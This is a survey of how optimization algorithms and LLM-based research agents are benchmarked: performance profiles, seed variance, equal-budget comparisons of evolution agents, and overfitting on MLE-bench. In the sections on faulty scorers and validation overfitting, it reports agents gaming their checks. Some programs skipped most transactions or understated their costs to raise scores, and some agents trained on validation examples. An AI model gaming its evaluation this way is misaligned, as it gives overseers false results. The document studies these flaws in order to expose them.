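A simple average of running times across many problems gives most weight to the hardest ones. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002), point out that researchers who computed such averages had to leave out any problem on which some method failed, which was unfair to the most robust methods. Rankings avoid this but don't show how large the differences between methods are.

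Their performance profile starts from the time t(p, s) that method s needs on problem p, and divides it by the best time of any method on that problem:

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (shortest time on p).

If a method fails on a problem, the ratio r(p, s) counts as infinite. The profile ρ_s(τ) is the share of problems on which r(p, s) is at most τ. At τ = 1, this is the share on which the method was fastest, and at very large τ, it is the share the method solved. In one of Dolan and Moré's comparisons, the program LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems, while SNOPT was fastest on fewer but solved over 90%. The better choice depends on whether a user cares more about speed or about getting an answer.

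*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) notes that other researchers had drawn similar graphs earlier, but that the 2002 paper made them mainstream. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) describes them as still among the most widely used tools in continuous optimization.

Performance profiles can mislead when they compare more than two methods. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A note on performance profiles for benchmarking software*, give a small example with times on five problems:

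| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Method A is fastest on four of the five problems. C is within a factor of two of the fastest on three problems and B on only two, so C looks like the runner-up. Without A, B is fastest on three problems and within a factor of two on all five, while C is within a factor of two on three, so B looks better than C. The times of B and C are the same in both comparisons, and only the fastest times they are measured against have changed. Gould and Scott found the same reversal in real data on 207 problems. They recommend removing the best method and redrawing the profiles to identify the second best.

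Moré and Wild's data profiles show the share of problems that each method solves within a given budget, without dividing by the best time, so users can compare methods at the budget they have. Moré and Wild measure the budget as the number of evaluations divided by one more than the number of variables, because problems with more variables usually take more evaluations. A benchmark for agents could use dollars or hours instead.

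COCO also uses this kind of graph. Hansen and colleagues explain that it lets readers compare results across publications because adding a new method does not change the old curves. This is true only if the targets are fixed. With Moré and Wild's target, a new method can lower f_L and so change every curve. Data profiles also don't show which problems a method solved, so two methods with identical curves may have solved different ones.

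MLGym, a 2025 benchmark from Meta and university researchers, applied performance profiles to AI research agents. It has 13 tasks, such as training image classifiers and finding strategies for games. Its developers ran five language models four times on each task, drew each model's profile from its best run on each task, and ranked the models by the area under their profiles. OpenAI's o1-preview came first, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came close at a small fraction of the cost, a difference the profiles do not show. The models usually improved on the baselines by finding better training settings and did not invent new algorithms.

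MLGym's ratios compare scores at a fixed budget, whereas Dolan and Moré's compare times. A ratio of scores changes with how the score is expressed. Accuracies of 96% and 98% differ by a factor of 1.02, but the corresponding error rates, 4% and 2%, differ by a factor of two. Taking the best of four runs also hides how reliable each model is.

### Disputes over baselines and seeds

In the 1995 paper "Testing heuristics: We have it all wrong", John Hooker doubted that competitions between algorithms were worth much, because they show which program is faster but not why. The outcome depends partly on how well each team writes and tunes its code, and researchers spend time on that instead of learning what makes a problem hard. Hooker wanted controlled experiments that change one feature of an algorithm or a problem at a time.

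Hooker's criticism of processor time became part of standard practice. COCO, for example, cites the paper and counts evaluations instead. Races are still common, but researchers now often add the kind of experiment Hooker wanted, usually called an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system and measure the effect. In one ablation, Sakana AI's evolution strategy kept 56% of its lead over CMA-ES on the anytime score with its networks switched off. Researchers would have credited the networks with the whole lead if they had only raced the full design against CMA-ES.

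The dispute over baselines intensified when researchers automated the design of neural networks. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested random search on two standard benchmarks, one with images and one with text. Random search that stopped poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method at the time. A good result was therefore weak evidence that a search strategy was clever, because experts had already chosen a set of possible designs in which random picks did well.

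The range of settings searched can also decide which method wins. Cooper, Lu and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021), repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. When they tuned only the learning rate, simple optimizers beat one called Adam. When they also tuned a second Adam setting, the difference disappeared. Significance tests did not protect against this, because they measure variation between runs and take the choice of settings as given.

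*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied such a check to AI agents that improve machine-learning models for scientific data. Random search and a more sophisticated tuning method, which could adjust only the existing settings, recovered a small fraction of the agents' gains. Half of the 20 starting models had already been tuned by their creators, so the agents were not just fixing neglected settings. But the agents could also change the models' structure. The result shows that this freedom was valuable, but not whether a simpler search with the same freedom would have done as well.

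The best-known dispute over seeds comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Peter Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from two different algorithms. Henderson and colleagues also noted that some papers reported only the best few of their runs, while others averaged fewer than five.

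Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021) asked how to report results honestly when, as in most laboratories, only a few runs are feasible. They recommended interval estimates in place of single numbers. To compute an interval, a researcher draws runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recalculates the overall score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval, which shows how far the score could vary. With very few runs, the interval can still be too narrow, because resampling cannot produce outcomes that never occurred in the original runs.

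One suggested overall score is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. Its serious drawback for scientific agents is that it discards the exceptionally good runs, which may be the reason for using the agent. If eight runs score 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 90 and 95, the interquartile mean is 47, and it would still be 47 if the last two runs had scored 51 and 52.

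Another of their measures, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another, averaged over tasks. In the earlier example, agent A scored 60, 62, 65, 70 and 88, and agent B scored 72, 74, 75, 77 and 78. Only A's 88 beats any of B's runs, so A wins 5 of the 25 possible pairs and its probability of improvement over B is 20%. This measures how often A wins when each agent gets one run, but not the margin. With three runs each, though, A had the higher expected best score.

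Research on agents has since adopted repeated runs and these summaries, though three runs per task remain common. *MELD* reports averages over three runs on 22 tasks, and an interquartile mean of 0.748 on the MLGym tasks, compared with 0.684 for the runner-up. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, shows in more detail what three runs can establish. An agent's score on a single task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, but its average over all tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top agent scored higher in its worst round (32.7%) than the runner-up did in its best (32.1%), but the agents in fifth to seventh place changed order from round to round.

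Those scores were stable because they were averaged over many tasks. A record on a single problem lacks this averaging, so three runs provide much less information about it.

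## Re-running agents under equal budgets

Published results for scientific agents rarely come from comparable budgets. For the popular problem of packing 26 circles into a square, *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) collected reported budgets ranging from about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidates in a single ThetaEvolve run. Most of the scores were the best of an unstated number of runs. In 2026 several groups reran agents with equal budgets, some of them dozens of times. Simple methods often did about as well as elaborate ones, and some apparent wins came from faulty scorers or lucky measurements.

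### Many short runs or a few long ones

In September 2026, Oved and colleagues compared three methods that evolve programs. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations and an archive, EvoX also evolves its own rule for choosing which programs to build on, and AdaEvolve adapts its search during a run. All three used GPT-5 mini. Each method ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, for a total of 600 runs and 120,000 proposed programs.

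Two of the tasks were mathematical: circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three came from computer systems. PRISM involves scheduling requests to language models, Cloudcast involves planning how to broadcast data at the lowest transfer cost, and the last task involves ordering transactions so that they finish quickly.

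A budget of 800 proposals allows 4 runs of 200 iterations or 40 runs of 20. Oved and colleagues compared such splits without new runs. They took the best score each run had reached by iteration t and used the best-of-k formula given earlier to calculate the expected best score of k runs. Repeating this for every k and t gives a grid of expected scores, in which all cells with the same product k × t use the same number of proposals.

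The best way to divide the budget between more runs and longer runs depended on the method. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Many papers give every method one long run, which suits EvoX much better than OpenEvolve on PRISM.

The ranking of methods also changed with the number of runs:

| Task and method | Expected score, 1 run | Best of 40 runs |
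|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 1,000): EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| Cloudcast (× 1,000): OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Cloudcast (× 1,000): AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn (× 100): EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| Heilbronn (× 100): OpenEvolve | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| Heilbronn (× 100): AdaEvolve | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last when each agent gets one run and first when each gets forty. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve leads with one run, but EvoX leads with forty.

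The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only 40 runs, each figure in it rests on one program. Oved and colleagues resampled the runs 2,000 times to see how often a small budget gives a different order from the full one. But that test treats the full-budget order in each resample as correct, so it can't show whether another 40 runs would give the same order.

### Scorers that rewarded skipped work

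On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the whole schedule takes. AdaEvolve's program had a makespan of 46 because it scheduled only one transaction from each workload of 100. The scorer checked that the listed transactions formed a valid order, but not that the list was complete. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one of its three workloads. Only EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, and it had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386.

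Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version of this exploit. With only three runs, the chance of seeing it would have been about 15%. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to use many runs, because extra runs test the scorer as well as the agent. It also shows that best-of-k scores can mislead, since a single exploit in 40 runs is enough to set the maximum.

The exploit distorted the averages too. AdaEvolve had the highest expected score for one run, 4,766. If both of the exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which is lower than the averages for EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229). The exploit probably also explains why AdaEvolve's best depth on this task appeared to be 40 iterations, because a run that finds the exploit early gains nothing from running longer.

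A month later, the same group reran the leading programs and checked their output. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, report a second flaw, this time in Cloudcast. Cloudcast's simulator calculated the price of a plan from network data that the program supplied, so a program could understate its own costs. Two of the 113 winning programs that they could check did this, including EvoX's best. Without that program, EvoX no longer led AdaEvolve on Cloudcast.

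This undercuts the most striking reversal in the September results. The Heilbronn reversal is sounder because that scorer checks where every point lies, but EvoX's lead there is under 1% and comes from one run of each method. Rankings can still change with the number of runs, but how often they do among real agents is less clear than the September tables suggest.

### What a proposal costs

Those comparisons gave each method the same number of proposals. But a prompt that asks for an improved program contains the current program and often several others, so it is longer than one that only describes the task. Oved and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A proposal took 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. A program written from the task description alone took 4,000 to 6,000.

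The usual test of whether evolution helps compares it with independent sampling, where the model writes each program from scratch. If both get the same number of proposals, evolution uses about six times as many tokens. Oved and colleagues repeated the test with equal tokens and applied the same validity checks to both. Evolution then beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the margin was 23% to 28%.

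They argue that the advantage of evolution is often an artifact of how the budget is measured, but their results support a milder conclusion. Measuring the budget in tokens instead of proposals reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%, because most combinations were already close to a tie. The largest apparent advantage, a factor of five on transaction scheduling, came from an exploit rather than the choice of unit, and it disappeared when they removed the exploit.

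A 5% margin can also matter. In circle packing, a total radius 4% below the best known value of 2.636 is about 2.53, which is worse than OpenEvolve's average single run. Oved and colleagues also drew only enough samples to match about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' tokens. At that point, evolution was still improving its results, while sampling had nearly stopped doing so.

Whether evolution is worth the tokens it uses depends on the language model as well as the task. When the three systems tasks were repeated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by 30% on average with equal tokens. On Cloudcast, its advantage was between 53% and 59%, compared with roughly 0% to 5% with GPT-5 mini.

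### Random sampling against purpose-built agents

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal had already asked in February 2026 whether elaborate agents beat much simpler methods at equal cost. One of their two baselines, random sampling, repeatedly prompts a language model for a complete program and keeps the best one. The other, sequential sampling, works in generations of 20 programs. Each new prompt includes three programs and their scores, picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation. After ten generations, the search restarts from scratch. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when building a prompt.

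Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also attempted. The purpose-built agent was ShinkaEvolve, and all the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with few hints. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published scores only for reference, because its budget is unknown.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
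|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
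| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods found the same value on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while random sampling beat it on two and lost on five. These results suggest that sequential sampling performs about as well as ShinkaEvolve and that random sampling performs somewhat worse.

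The main objection is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. Gideoni and colleagues explain that running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. They estimated how much the baselines' results would vary by resampling the programs, but they could not do this for a single ShinkaEvolve run. Results can vary widely between runs. When *CodeEvolve* ran ShinkaEvolve three times on circle packing with a different language model, the best run scored 2.616 but the average was only 2.476. With only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, several of the nine comparisons could easily have had the opposite result.

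The $20 budget was also small. On the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, the searches stopped at 438 or below, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. A tie at $20 doesn't show that the methods would tie at $2,000. Gideoni and colleagues reply that $20 is more than the roughly $12 ShinkaEvolve's developers spent on circle packing. They also point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment searching for mathematical proofs and still found a very simple agent competitive with AlphaEvolve.

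Two further comparisons equalized something other than money. ALE-Bench contains hard optimization problems, such as planning and scheduling, where programs can only search for good approximate answers. Each method wrote 50 programs for each of ten problems, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them. ShinkaEvolve develops its programs strictly one after another, often through small edits, and 50 steps may be too few for this approach to work well.

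On MLE-bench, which consists of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, the purpose-built agent AIDE and the baselines each had 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten competitions. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, and random sampling beat it on only two. AIDE and sequential sampling each reached the bronze-medal standard in five. The baselines were less simple here because almost no program worked at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues added a step in which the model reads the error messages and repairs its code. Feedback from failed attempts seems to have mattered on this benchmark, even if the rest of AIDE's machinery did not.

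### Reformulated problems and hints

Some of the ties in the mathematical results occurred because the search had only a few numbers to adjust. The uncertainty inequality concerns how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined, and a search tries to lower an upper bound on a constant. In the version AlphaEvolve used, each candidate is a combination of a few standard polynomials, fixed by just three numbers. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the $20 comparison reached 0.3521.

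Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem, allowing four more polynomials and rescaling them all to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods found a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from all the searching in the old one. They conclude that the space of possible answers limits the result, and that any reasonable search will reach that limit.

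That conclusion fits the uncertainty inequality well, since almost any method can search three numbers thoroughly. The evidence that it holds more widely is weaker. In three other problems, Gideoni and colleagues made the space smaller, and every method got worse by a similar amount. For example, when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed circles with a total radius of 2.514. A tight restriction therefore makes methods look alike, but they can still differ in a large space, as they did on the kissing number and the Heilbronn problem.

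People chose the formulation in all of these experiments, so they share the credit for the results, as do the experts who set up AlphaEvolve's problems. People may also deserve credit for hints they put in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known total, advice to place larger circles near the centre, and a recommended optimization routine. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs. With a prompt that only described the task, it did so in one run out of three. Six runs are too few to be sure that the hints helped, because this difference would arise by chance one time in five if they had no effect.

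With the same hints, the baselines' scores fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for random sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes they had seen ShinkaEvolve make, so a prompt can favour one agent even if every agent receives it. The effect also varies between problems. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) found that removing the initial hints and code made no difference to their circle-packing results but clearly worsened their results on Erdős' minimum overlap.

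### Choosing a design from noisy scores

The mathematical problems have exact scorers. Gideoni and colleagues also studied a task with a noisy scorer, in which an agent designs scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that answers a question through a series of calls to a language model, for example by asking for several solutions and then for a critique of each. The scaffolds used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. During the search, each scaffold attempted the 30 questions from 2024 three times. They then tested the winning scaffold on the held-out 2025 questions.

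ShinkaEvolve, an older agent called ADAS and random sampling were each used to search for scaffolds this way. For comparison, Gideoni and colleagues used a hand-made majority vote scaffold, which runs the model on the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Between the two years, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every scaffold the searches selected, but by only about 5 points for the majority vote. On the 2025 questions, the majority vote was more accurate than all the selected scaffolds.

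Selection on noisy scores can account for a gap of this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each 2025 question would have to be repeated about 60 times to reduce the standard deviation of the score to half a point, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three repetitions. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest score would then be, on average, about 5 points above their true score. The majority vote also fell by 5 points, presumably because the 2025 questions were harder, so the total expected drop is about 10 points.

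Evaluating the chosen scaffolds again with ten repetitions gave lower scores on the 2024 questions, as expected if luck had raised the earlier ones. The apparent advantage of random sampling over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared. The probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat random sampling's in a single evaluation was 0.49, or about even.

One remedy is to evaluate in stages, which Gideoni and colleagues call an evaluation cascade. Every scaffold gets a noisy score from a few repetitions, and only the top 20% are evaluated more carefully. If the first stage takes three repetitions and the second takes ten, the average is 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 repetitions per scaffold, half as many as giving all of them ten. However, a good scaffold may score poorly by chance in the first stage and never reach the second.

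They also changed the rule for choosing a winner. Their probability of dominance extends the probability of improvement from two methods to many. Take one score at random from each method. The probability of dominance of method A₁ over its rivals A₂, …, A_M is the chance that A₁'s score is the highest:

P(A₁ > A₂, A₃, …, A_M),

with ties shared among the tied methods. For a few methods one can count all the combinations, and for many, random draws give a good estimate.

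In the earlier examples, agent A scored 60, 62, 65, 70 and 88, and agent B scored 72, 74, 75, 77 and 78. If we add an agent C that always scores 73, A is highest only when it draws its 88, so its probability of dominance is 20%. C beats A in 80% of draws but beats B in only 20%, so it comes first in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of draws. B comes first in the remaining 64%, so it is the best choice.

The probability of dominance guards against favoring a design whose average depends on a few extreme scores. In an example from Gideoni and colleagues, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% once in ten. The second scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses 90% of the comparisons. A user who needs dependable answers would prefer the first, but someone searching for records would prefer the second. The probability of dominance also depends on which designs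 are being compared, and adding several close copies of a good design lowers the probability for each of them.

With both remedies, random sampling found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions than all those chosen from noisy scores. It performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Better selection therefore recovered most of the performance lost to noisy scores, but none of the dozens of designs evaluated was clearly better than majority voting, a simple idea that people already had.

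### Classical optimizers on autoresearch

The experiments so far compared language models with each other. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared them with optimizers that contain no language model. The task was autoresearch, Karpathy's loop of five-minute training runs. They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran each method three times.

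Eight of the nine methods could change only 14 numbers and options in the training script, such as the network's depth, the batch size and several learning rates. A program extracted these settings, but Ferreira and colleagues chose the allowed ranges by hand. The ninth method was closest to Karpathy's agent and could rewrite the whole training file. All nine started from a loss of about 0.991 (lower is better). The table includes later runs in which the code-editing agent and the hybrid used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The other language-model methods used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model.

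| Method | Type | Average best loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | hybrid | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| Centaur | hybrid | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| TPE | classical | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 | language model | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| SMAC | classical | 0.9778 | 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | classical | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent | language model | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
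| LLAMBO, original design | language model | 0.9862 | 0.0041 |
| Random search | classical | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| LLAMBO, later version | language model | 0.9882 | 0.0012 |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | language model | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

TPE and SMAC build statistical models of which settings have worked so far, and CMA-ES is the evolution strategy described earlier. When language models could change only the 14 settings, all three classical methods clearly beat them, and two of the language-model methods did worse than random search.

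Crashes explain much of this. Large networks and batches ran out of memory, and a crashed trial gave the optimizer little information about the loss. Random search crashed in 56% of its trials, TPE in 11% and CMA-ES in 16%. LLAMBO uses a language model to predict how well settings will do. Its original design crashed in 48% of trials, although its model was given every earlier failure. The later version, which hid failed trials from the model, crashed in 61%. The agent limited to 14 settings crashed in only 1% of trials, but its changes were so small that it hardly improved on the starting point.

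Editing code narrowed the gap. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the code-editing agent fell short of TPE even with Opus 4.6, but the difference is 0.0002 with a standard error of about 0.0019 (three runs each), so the result is better read as a tie. With the smaller Qwen model, the agent was probably worse than TPE, though three runs leave some doubt.

The hybrid, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES keeps a best guess for all the settings, a step size, and a matrix that describes which settings should change together. In 30% of trials, the language model receives this information and the recent results, and may replace CMA-ES's proposal with its own. CMA-ES then updates using the result, whether or not the model replaced its proposal. In one example, the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern that uses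 less memory.

Centaur with Opus 4.6 had the best average loss, 0.0029 below TPE's. This gap is a little over twice the standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The smaller versions of Centaur did not beat TPE by more than chance could explain. It is unclear how the language model helped. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, it made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of the improvements. It may have steered CMA-ES away from bad regions, since results varied much less between runs of Centaur than between runs of CMA-ES alone. Raising the language model's share of proposals to 80% increased the loss to 0.9849 with a very small model and 0.9902 with the mid-sized one.

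CMA-ES would have ranked first among the original nine methods if only each method's best run counted, with a loss of 0.9741. But another of its three runs reached only 0.9829, and on average it was behind Centaur, TPE and SMAC.

The 24-hour budget excluded the time that language models spent thinking, which favoured them. The classical methods benefited from the sensible ranges people had chosen for the 14 settings, and the code-editing agent had to return the whole file in one reply, without tools for looking things up or testing its code. Karpathy's own agent also found changes that tuning the 14 settings could not have found, such as the missing multiplier in the attention mechanism. The benchmark covers a single small training task, where good settings may account for most of the available gain.

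### Later tests and newer models

Several groups have since tested parts of these findings. Building on earlier programs seems to help on many tasks. Xing and colleagues tried different ways of dividing a fixed number of calls, running small open models ten times for each. With 128 calls, refining the best program over several generations beat a single batch of samples by up to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The gain was smaller on tasks the models had nearly solved, and part of it comes from picking the best division after seeing the results.

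Two other groups found the same with equal numbers of proposals. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which studies programs that divide up mobile network capacity, gave each method ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. Over three runs, *CodeEvolve*'s full method had a better average than repeated prompting on every benchmark. Neither comparison gave the methods equal tokens, so both probably overstate the advantage somewhat.

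Elaborate harnesses have a weaker record. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) added components of OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover one at a time to a plain method that always edits the best program so far. They tested 30 variants on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model responses. They ran each variant five times per combination, and the plain method 30 or 100 times.

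The most successful variant edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. Taken alone, its advantage over the plain method would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But one such result among 30 variants is not surprising, and the advantage was not significant after correcting for the number of variants. The complete OpenEvolve design ranked last. However, the comparison was limited to small models, with at most 120 billion parameters, and to runs of at most 1,600 responses. OpenEvolve's separate populations and archives might be more useful in much longer searches.

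Gupta and colleagues also found a better use for a budget of five full runs. They started 12 runs with different variants and stopped the weakest at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter points, leaving five, then two, then one. In simulations based on the logged runs, the average normalized score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the plain method.

Beck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a method that samples up to 512 edits of the best program, keeps the best edit and repeats. The method beat repeated sampling on circle packing and set a new record among published methods in under five hours. But the record exceeds the previous one by less than a hundred-millionth, far less than the differences between runs of the same method, so it is little evidence of greater capability.

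These tests count proposals or model calls, but the most capable agents now do much more with each attempt. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) let agents read files, run their code and fix mistakes before submitting a candidate. When each system had 40 million tokens for circle packing, these agents produced fewer, more carefully developed candidates than OpenEvolve and scored higher. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals could not have shown this, because it would have given the agents several times as many tokens. The result covers only one task, though, and the two systems differed in several other ways.

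Some of the gains late in an evolutionary run may still come from ordinary tuning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined the code from 121 runs. About 30% of the lines agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, using a classical optimizer to adjust the numbers in a single intermediate program often matched or beat the run's final result.

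It is still unclear whether agents built on newer models do more than tune settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the autoresearch comparison as evidence that code edits can amount to a search over settings. In August 2026, Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude 5 models and others try to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the original learning method and altered such things as settings, model size or training time. The other 122 changed the learning method and scored higher on average, 0.226 against 0.126, on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning changed the learning method far more often, so the higher scores may partly reflect the extra effort. Chi and colleagues did not run a classical optimizer on the same projects,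 so it is hard to say how much of the improvement tuning alone would have achieved.

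## Benchmark overfitting, leaked answers and faulty scorers

Equal budgets make a comparison fairer, but a score can still rise without any gain in capability. The agent may overfit a validation set that it reuses, have access to the answer, or exploit a flaw in the scorer. These problems need different remedies, and overfitting has often been milder than researchers feared.

### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

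*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied overfitting on 22 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per competition. The agent trained its programs on part of the training data, scored them on the rest (the validation set), and submitted the one with the highest score. A submission succeeded if its score on the held-out test data would have won a medal.

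AIDE's medal rate kept rising throughout the 24 hours when measured by validation scores, but it levelled off and then fell slightly when measured by test scores. Toledo and colleagues also picked each agent's final program by its test score, which no real agent could do. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. The best agent's normal rate was 47%. The agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. But the 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could gain, because the highest test score is partly due to luck.

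Toledo and colleagues called the gap systematic overfitting, but several of them later helped test that explanation and reached a different one. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of scoring programs on 30 MLE-bench competitions. In the older method, each program split the data itself and reported its own score, so an easy split or a bug could inflate that score. In the new method, a separate process split the data once, hid the labels used for scoring and scored every program. It also set aside another part of the data for choosing the final program.

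The measure of success was percentile rank, the agent's position among the human entries on the Kaggle leaderboard. With self-reported scores, the average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. With the separate scorer, it was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. The standard errors are about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two scoring methods.

Choosing the final program on unseen data made almost no difference, though it should have helped noticeably if the agents had overfitted the data they searched against. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, and they warn that true overfitting may still appear with more compute. They tested the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside scorer together, so their experiment does not show which change helped most.

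### Evidence that reused test sets hold up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, apparently with little harm. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image datasets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images, but improvements on the old test set largely carried over. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. They compared the public rankings, which contestants could see and respond to, with the final rankings on separate data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

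*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found the same with AI agents. An agent built on Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, for up to several hundred iterations each. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the agent saw only its scores on these sets. Its validation and held-out scores stayed close to each other throughout.

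Their explanation is that good training recipes are short. A recipe consists mostly of familiar choices, such as the network type, optimizer and batch size, so it can be described in a few words, which can't carry much information about particular validation examples. To test this, they gave a second agent the training data and a summary of the recipe in at most 32 tokens. It came within 5% of the first agent's validation performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, the agent was told only whether each model beat the best so far, and it did as well as an agent that saw full scores.

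The result changed when agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs. Some agents trained on those examples. Bertran and colleagues checked 102 of the models that set a new validation record, and 38 of them did more than 10% better on the validation examples than on held-out ones. These false gains disappeared when a second agent tried to reproduce them from a short description.

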